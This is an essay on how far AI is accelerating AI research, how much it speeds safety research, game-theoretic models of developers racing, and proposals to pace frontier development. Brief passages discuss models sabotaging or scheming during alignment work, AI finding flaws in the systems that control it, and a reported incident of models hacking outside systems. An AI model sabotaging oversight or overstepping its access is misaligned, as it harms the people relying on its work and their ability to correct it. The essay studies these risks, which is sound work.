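The main public evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR had stronger evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their work, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

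Researchers have to work much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is employed by METR but did not work on the assessment.

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. AI has mainly sped up the algorithms, so they must be improving about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
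2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up in labor has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI speeds up people's work by a factor of about 12. But Wehner's forecast is about the progress of a field, so capability research has not yet passed his tenfold mark.

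The second step is encouraging for safety research, which Wehner rated as needing less compute. If labor and compute matter equally, making labor ten times as productive makes progress 3.2 times as fast (the square root of ten). If labor matters more, with an exponent of 0.8 instead of 0.5, progress becomes 6.3 times as fast. Safety research could therefore gain more than capability research from the same AI, provided the AI is equally good at both.

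On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold requires two years of ordinary progress in one year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. The company can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting this pace. Anthropic relied on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not claim to have observed the doubling in current models.

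A rule based on expectations makes sense because benchmark results reveal faster progress only after the research behind it is over. Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only afterward. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, but METR calculated 1.97, just under two, from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

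Some well-informed forecasters had expected much less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself and uses the gains to improve further.) METR found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising again, but Anthropic redacted that analysis as well.

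### Nobody has measured the speed-up in safety research

No comparable figure seems to exist for safety research. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether models that were already helping to develop their successors could help alignment researchers in the same way. The best answers so far come from experiments on particular tasks.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes the most encouraging example. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten common failures out of other models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Their best methods significantly reduced each failure. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The best methods could outperform ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged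 2.5 years of AI safety experience and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea.

The experiment compared the agents' best methods with one-shot ideas from people, who might have done better if they could have tested and revised them. It also did not measure how much sooner a safety team would finish its work. More importantly, researchers already knew how to recognize and score these ten failures. Given Wehner's forecast, we would expect AI to do well on such problems, and the result is little evidence of how well it would handle failures that nobody can yet detect.

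AI did worse on tasks that call for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November tests of public models. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result fits poorly with Wehner's ranking, which put tests for dangerous capabilities ahead of every other safety area, although he had rated their feedback as poor.

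The only estimate of an overall speed-up is one researcher's guess, in *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, that 6 to 12 months of better tools might speed up their work by 1.5 to 2 times compared with a year earlier. They had once expected a larger speed-up. Their project had moved from toy models, where experiments took less than an hour and had fairly concrete measures of success, to real models, where experiments took more than three hours and the measures were less clear. AI can write the code for either kind of experiment, but it can't easily shorten a training run or determine what the result means.

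### Should anyone make AI better at alignment research?

If AI is weak at the reasoning that alignment research needs, safety researchers could try to improve that reasoning. Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue that people can hand alignment research over to AI only when it is broadly aligned, good at AI research and good at messy conceptual problems. They think the handover is safer with less capable models, so they suggest speeding up the skills that alignment research needs while advancing general capability as little as possible. Wei Dai suggests making AI better at strategy so that it can help bring about a pause. He warns that this works only if the AI is aligned, and that it could make matters worse.

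A critic of all these proposals argued in 2026 that AI struggles with AI research for many of the same reasons it struggles with alignment research: it handles messy concepts badly, and it is unreliable when nobody can check the answer. Fixing those weaknesses would probably speed up both. Even a narrow method can have wider effects. Asking a model to "think step by step" once seemed a harmless way to get better answers, but it helped lead to the reasoning models that advanced capabilities. Faster progress would also leave people less time to pass laws or build ways to verify an agreement, and better AI would not speed up all of that work.

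The critic also argues that an AI that can do good alignment research is of little use if nobody can tell whether it is doing so honestly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI helps people align the next and estimate the probability that it is not scheming. The plan requires a first generation that is not scheming. If trust is the bottleneck, research that makes current models more trustworthy should come before research that makes them more skilled, especially since skill may improve anyway.

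A supporter who has helped build a dataset of decision theory problems replied that AI companies already spend heavily on making models better at AI research, so outsiders can add little. The companies put much less effort into moral philosophy or the foundations of decision theory, where a small project might make a real difference. The supporter also argued that reinforcement learning can find rare, brilliant ideas in mathematics because a program can pick them out from a billion attempts, but that this doesn't work in philosophy. Training methods that suit philosophy may therefore be of little use for AI research. The supporter considers current models aligned well enough that greater skill makes them more useful, and points out that Claude Opus 5.5 helps with experimental alignment work far more than Opus 4.1 did.

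The supporter worried more about skills that would help AI take over and that companies are not already trying to teach. For example, research on alignment reasoning could make models much better at finding flaws in the systems meant to control them. In such cases, the researchers could not excuse themselves by saying that companies would have done it anyway.

METR's November results give each side some support. Models still lag behind people at judging philosophical arguments after years of heavy investment in AI, which suggests that companies have not fixed this weakness as a by-product of other work. But METR included these tasks because it thinks such judgment is relevant to automating AI research. If METR is right, a model that reasons better about philosophy may also be better at choosing which experiments to run.

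Researchers could settle much of the disagreement about overlap by training two copies of a model, one with extra material on conceptual reasoning and one without, and comparing them on alignment problems and AI research tasks. The supporter's case would be stronger if the extra material improved performance much more on alignment than on AI research, and if other developers could not get large capability gains by applying the same method elsewhere. The critic has said that similar evidence, examples of someone improving a narrow skill without finding a more general technique, would be a reason to reconsider.

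Whether models can be trusted to do alignment work needs a different test from whether they are skilled enough. Researchers could ask models to do alignment work, secretly instruct some of them to sabotage it, and measure how often expert reviewers notice. If reviewers miss most of the sabotage, making the models more skilled will not make their work safe to rely on. Even if reviewers catch most of it, some doubt would remain, because a model that schemes on its own initiative may hide its sabotage better than one following instructions.

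### Less time with each generation

However good AI becomes at safety research, people need time to use it before the next generation arrives. If racing halves that time, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume for simplicity, less safety work gets done by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. They add that competition encourages companies to assign more of their people and AI systems to capability research, which reduces the amount of safety work further.

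The same reasoning applies when AI causes the acceleration. Suppose that a generation used to last 12 months and now lasts six. Safety research has to go twice as fast to get the same amount done per generation. If AI speeds it up by 1.5 times, the lower end of the researcher's guess, six months produce what nine months used to, so a quarter less gets done per generation. If AI speeds it up by two times, the upper end, the same amount gets done as before. To get more done per generation, safety research has to speed up by more than capability research does. Some of it can't, because an experiment that needs to run for eight months won't fit into a six-month generation.

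People who favor racing reply that stronger models help alignment research, both as subjects to study and as researchers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge this but note that many dangers also need a social response. Governments must debate and pass laws, rival countries must negotiate, and institutions must adapt. AI may help with some of this, but getting a stronger model six months earlier will not make a legislature deliberate twice as fast.

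Developers could give safety research the first use of each new model. Wehner suggests, for example, that a company could use a new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. That month would be a twelfth of the model's useful life if models were replaced every 12 months, and a sixth if they were replaced every six. The head start would therefore help safety research more as progress accelerates, but a company in a race would also find it harder to delay its capability research by a month.

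## Can a developer wait for safety work while rivals press on?

Any developer can hold a system back until its safeguard is ready. But a rival may deploy an equally dangerous system in the meantime, and the careful developer will then have fallen behind without protecting anyone. Whether waiting makes sense therefore depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

### When both sides would rather wait

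Carlsmith imagines two countries, A and B, that could each build superintelligence. A expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if B does, because A thinks B is less careful. If neither rushes, safety researchers have more time and the risk falls to 10%.

If B rushes, A has good reason to rush too. Finishing first lowers the risk of extinction and, if humanity survives, gives A more say in the world that follows. But if B waits, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and A may not think winning is worth that risk.

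To see when A should wait, we need to put values on the outcomes. Suppose A values extinction at 0, a world led by A at 1, a world led by B at 0.5 and a shared world at 0.75. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The expected values for A are:

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| A rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A's best choice is to do whatever B does. If B's best choice is also to match A, the two stable outcomes are that both wait or both rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

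In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both waited. Axios applied the term to AI companies in July 2026. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if A thinks a world led by B is as bad as extinction. A shared world is then worth 0.5 to A, so A gets 0.45 if both wait and 0.50 if it rushes alone. With Carlsmith's probabilities, A prefers to wait if B does, as long as A values a world led by B at more than about 0.11.

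Even in a stag hunt, waiting is risky because the other developer may not wait. With the values in the table, A should wait only if it thinks B is at least 46% likely to wait. This threshold rises to 76% if A values a world led by B at 0.25 instead of 0.5. It also rises if safety research achieves less during the wait, reaching 86% if waiting lowers the risk to 30% instead of 10%. More productive safety research therefore makes it easier for rivals to wait for each other.

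Carlsmith doesn't claim that real countries are playing a stag hunt. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush whatever others do, and won't want an agreement. But if each side announces that the other is bound to cheat, both will rush even if both would have preferred to wait.

### Why companies race

In a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses, once, a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest skill level minus precaution level. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's precaution level.

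As in the model by Stafford and colleagues, the result depends on enmity, which here runs from 0 (a team is just as happy if a rival succeeds safely) to 1 (it considers that as bad as a disaster). If the teams know one another's skill, the leading team takes

precautions = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. If it took any more, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, it is 40%. A developer can therefore afford to be careful if it is well ahead or if its rivals don't much mind losing.

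Companies may race even when they would all be better off if nobody built AGI. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn examine this in a 2026 working paper, described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Dividing the same total among more companies shifts resources toward speed and makes a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives. A company can expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size, but companies race above that size too, even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value for them.

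Racing to build AGI can be rational even when winning has a negative expected value, because losing may be worse. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it, a catastrophe is worth −300 to every company, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Winning is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20. Losing to a rival is worth −90, because the loser faces the same danger without the prize. Each company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so.

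In this model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can make a catastrophe more or less likely, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help, but only in some circumstances.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much the race adds to the danger. Three companies go through the same 18-month takeoff period as in his model of a single company. Each chooses how much of its compute goes to capability research, and the one that arrives first has the best chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three. The results are:

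| Who slows down | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 months | 75% |
| One company | 69 months for that company, 20 for its rivals | 57% |
| All three, by at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, for as long as maximizes their joint profits | 69 months | 6% |

The company that slows down alone achieves about 27% of what a common rule would. Its rivals also cut capability research, from 50% of their compute to 35%, but they remain dangerous. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to slow down alone. A company that is ahead can "burn" its lead by using it for safety work, but only for as long as the lead lasts. A company without a lead can drop out of the race and still publish safety research that the others use.

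A common rule works so much better because a racing company has little reason to accept delay. In Gan's model, a racing company finds a month's delay worthwhile only if it lowers the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, 0.25 points is enough. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of the difference, and another 0.5 points arise because each company counts only its own third of the hazard it adds.

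These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan sets the strength of the competition so that companies choose to put 50% of their compute into capability research, so the model can't test whether competition causes that choice. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller reduction in absolute terms.

The race also reduces the benefit of better safety research. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and companies keep the same speed, the probability falls from 75% to 63%. But the companies respond by putting more compute into capability research, so it falls only to 66%.

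### Knowing that a rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why such an agreement is so hard to get.

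In their model, two companies develop a technology at the same speed until each one stops. Stopping is permanent, but a company keeps earning money from what it has already built. It earns more if its own technology is more advanced and less if its rival's is. Development carries a risk of disaster that stays constant or rises as the technology advances, and a disaster wipes out both companies' profits. The risk ends when both have stopped.

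Suppose that each company sees immediately when the other stops. A company can compare how much another month of development would raise its future profits with the chance of disaster in that month. If the work would raise profits by 4% and the chance of disaster is 1%, it continues. Eventually the two percentages are equal, and the company would stop if it could count on its rival not advancing. It can, because the rival will see it stop, make the same comparison and stop too. The frontier therefore never goes beyond this point, but it goes at least as far as a company would take it if its rival had never started.

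If companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop loses ground while the other continues unaware. Both may then race forever, which in this model makes disaster certain. If they learn quickly enough, both always stop eventually, but each tries to stop second. They overshoot the safe-monitoring limit by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

A company may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. If this fear is strong on both sides, the companies always race until disaster strikes. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or never. If it is weak, two reasonable companies will probably stop. When the fear is moderate, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can do harm, because each company loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Still faster news solves the problem, because a company that stops can quickly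 prove it.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information about rivals could make a race more dangerous, but in their model each team chooses its precautions only once. A team that learns a rival is close behind can cut its precautions, but it can't pause and wait for the rival to do the same. Such information is more useful in a long race in which companies can watch and respond to each other.

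### A safety threshold that rises

It is odd to assume that companies only waiting for a safeguard would stop permanently. In a separate paper from September 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let the companies slow down, pause and start again. In their model, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, more slowly than the companies can develop capability at full speed. Capability is safe below the threshold and dangerous for as long as it stays above it, even during a pause.

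If two equally advanced companies keep exactly to the threshold, they face no risk, but their profits grow more slowly. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of full development speed. The companies are better off together at the threshold than racing forever if

hazard from racing > (1 − g) × growth in profits from racing

Suppose that racing makes each company's profits grow by 10% a year. If safety advances at half of full speed, keeping to the threshold lowers that growth by 5 percentage points, so both companies prefer to keep to it when the hazard from racing is above 5% a year. If safety advances at 80% of full speed, they prefer to do so when the hazard is above 2%. Faster safety research reduces the profit growth that companies lose by waiting, which adds to the case for doing more safety research.

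But companies that would all prefer to wait together may still race. In the model, they race when the hazard is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they can pace themselves without a government forcing them to. In between, either outcome is possible. The companies also count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so they could accept a hazard that is far too high for everyone else.

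Secrecy makes pacing harder. A company that can develop a model internally for months before outsiders see it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to cheat. A rule that covers only released models would therefore give companies little reason to trust each other.

### Falling behind in a mock race

Fernández Domingos and Han ran a mock AI race that offers some evidence about how people behave in such situations. In each round, each player earned 1 unit if both chose safe development and 2 units if both chose unsafe development. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had advanced further won 100 units, and the players split the prize if they tied.

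A winner could still lose everything in a setback. The chance of this was the group's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had done so in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The 60% and 90% groups had similar results, and people's general attitude to risk had no clear effect on their choices. Both findings contradicted what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment. They then looked for other explanations, and the clearest was the opponent's last move. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

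The experiment gives weaker evidence that people become reckless when they fall behind than that they copy a rival's recklessness. If both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. If a player had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimates suggest that a lead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely.

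It is also unclear how far the results apply to AI companies. The players were recruited online for a short game. Apart from the setback, two unsafe players earned more than two safe ones, so the players had less to gain from restraint than the countries in Carlsmith's game. Companies also don't always match a rival's speed. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July 2026 incident without waiting for rivals to do the same.

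### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that incident, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder explains that they wanted to be able to slow development if necessary, but they did not ask for a pause.

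The signatories' reasoning is close to the models above. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* reports that they think society may need more time to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. But each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together.

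The letter launched with 1,134 signatures, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and Willison later counted 1,324. The signers included Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In September, Amodei published an essay calling on companies to slow down, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk voiced support.

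One objection to waiting is that China would overtake the United States. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at about four to eight months. But they estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by learning from American models and methods. The United States could use that year for safety work and speed up again if China came close. They also argue that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so China might obtain the results of a race anyway. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

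This reply is reasonable for a slowdown of up to a year, though it rests on rough estimates by people who favor pacing. A longer slowdown would need China's cooperation. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic". A government that suspects a trick has little reason to expect the other side to wait, so in Carlsmith's game it would rush.

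Critics also doubt that the companies mean it, since they continue to race. But a company that would wait only if its rivals did will race until it has some assurance that they will wait, so racing doesn't prove that it is insincere. Companies' behavior when restraint puts them at a disadvantage is better evidence, and so far it is mixed. By late September, OpenAI had paused training for a second time since July (Parekh, 2026). Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could make confident safety decisions, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, and the *New York Times* reported that its executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. A more demanding test would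 be whether companies let outsiders check how they use their compute.

A third concern is that regulation would protect the companies that are already ahead. This is a real danger because large companies can more easily afford lawyers and audits, and the signatories work for the companies that would benefit. How much a rule favors them depends on its design. If companies must devote a share of their compute to safety, larger companies must set aside more, and a requirement to publish research helps smaller competitors. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, having fewer companies can make the race safer, but Carlsmith worries that efforts to restrain AI will concentrate power in too few hands.

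### Four ways to pace development

The letter did not specify how pacing would work. A week later, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published four options for the United States and called them tentative.

The simplest option is a pause on improving frontier models, including those used only inside companies. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. Companies could still prepare data for later training and find ways to run existing models more efficiently. Lifland and colleagues see a pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

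Another option is to require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to serving customers and to safety research. For example, they might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Auditors with access to the companies' systems would check the figures. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy data generated by other companies' AI. Otherwise, a company posing as a customer could do capability research for them.

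A company could fill its safety quota with capability research by labelling it as safety research. Compulsory publication makes capability research on the reserved compute unprofitable. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and would give the company an advantage worth $30 million if it stayed secret. If the company has to publish the code and results, its rivals get the same improvement free, so it loses most of its advantage but still pays the $10 million. Auditors then only have to check that the company published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose.

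A company that must publish everything will avoid using its best models and code in safety experiments, which makes the research less relevant to the systems that matter. Lifland and colleagues would therefore allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask the auditors for more exceptions. Publication also spreads capability gains rather than preventing them, which could help every company move faster, including foreign ones. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capability research, and raise it only if the system worked.

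If spending 25% of compute on safety research advances capability as much as spending an extra 5% on capability directly, capability research would have the equivalent of 10% of compute. In Gan's model, a shared limit of 10% on capability research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 52%, and a 5% limit lowers it to 40%. Both figures keep safety research at 5% of compute, so raising it to 25% should lower the risk further.

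Gan also considers having companies publish all their capability findings, not just those from a safety quota. If every company published immediately, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to race. In the model, they would slow down as much as under a common rule. In practice, companies would delay publishing some findings or withhold them, and the model leaves out foreign rivals.

Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after its training ends. This would make it harder for a new model to sabotage AI research or influence the goals of its successor. The public would also get access to new models before AI researchers could use them, giving society more time to adapt. The rule would matter most if progress were fast. The lag would halve AI's usefulness for research if that usefulness doubled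 every nine months, and cut it to an eighth if it doubled every three. People who doubt that AI will speed up AI research therefore have little reason to object.

The most ambitious option is for the government to limit each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, perhaps to an average of 1% a month. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk. That limit is extremely high, since three companies each running a 1% risk every month for 18 months would create a total risk of about 42%. US aviation rules allow an aircraft a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and an existential catastrophe would be far worse than a plane crash.

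A risk ceiling targets the danger itself. A company could stay under it by choosing a safer design or withdrawing a model that misbehaved, and could move faster when it had good evidence of safety. Fixed compute shares mostly add time early on, when models are weaker and the extra time is less useful. Compute shares are cruder, but they are harder to manipulate than a ceiling, which is only as reliable as the assessors' estimates. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

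Lifland and colleagues are confident that strict pacing should begin around the time AI can automate coding. Their median forecasts for that fall between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether strict pacing should begin now, but all of them favor trying a moderate version immediately. They think the most useful trial would be a safety share of 5% to 20%, because nobody has yet worked out the details of the publication rule.

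### What governments have done since

The US government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. On August 4, White House officials met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss how the government would review frontier models before launch (SiliconANGLE, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private*, 2026). The result was a voluntary framework whose details remained confidential, which annoyed smaller AI companies, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

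The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Its six signatories agreed to monitoring and outside audits, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

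The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so it has little effect on the race in Gan's model. Even if audits led every company to raise safety research from 5% of compute to 25%, the companies would put all the rest into capability research. The probability of catastrophe would then be about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. The model can't be used to estimate the benefit of the monitoring itself. The accord allows its commitments to become law later, but each company would still be free to choose its own speed.

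Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that by mid-November, supporters of pacing still had not agreed on how to define or enforce it. Leicht expects governments to try pacing anyway as AI progress or further incidents alarm them, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.
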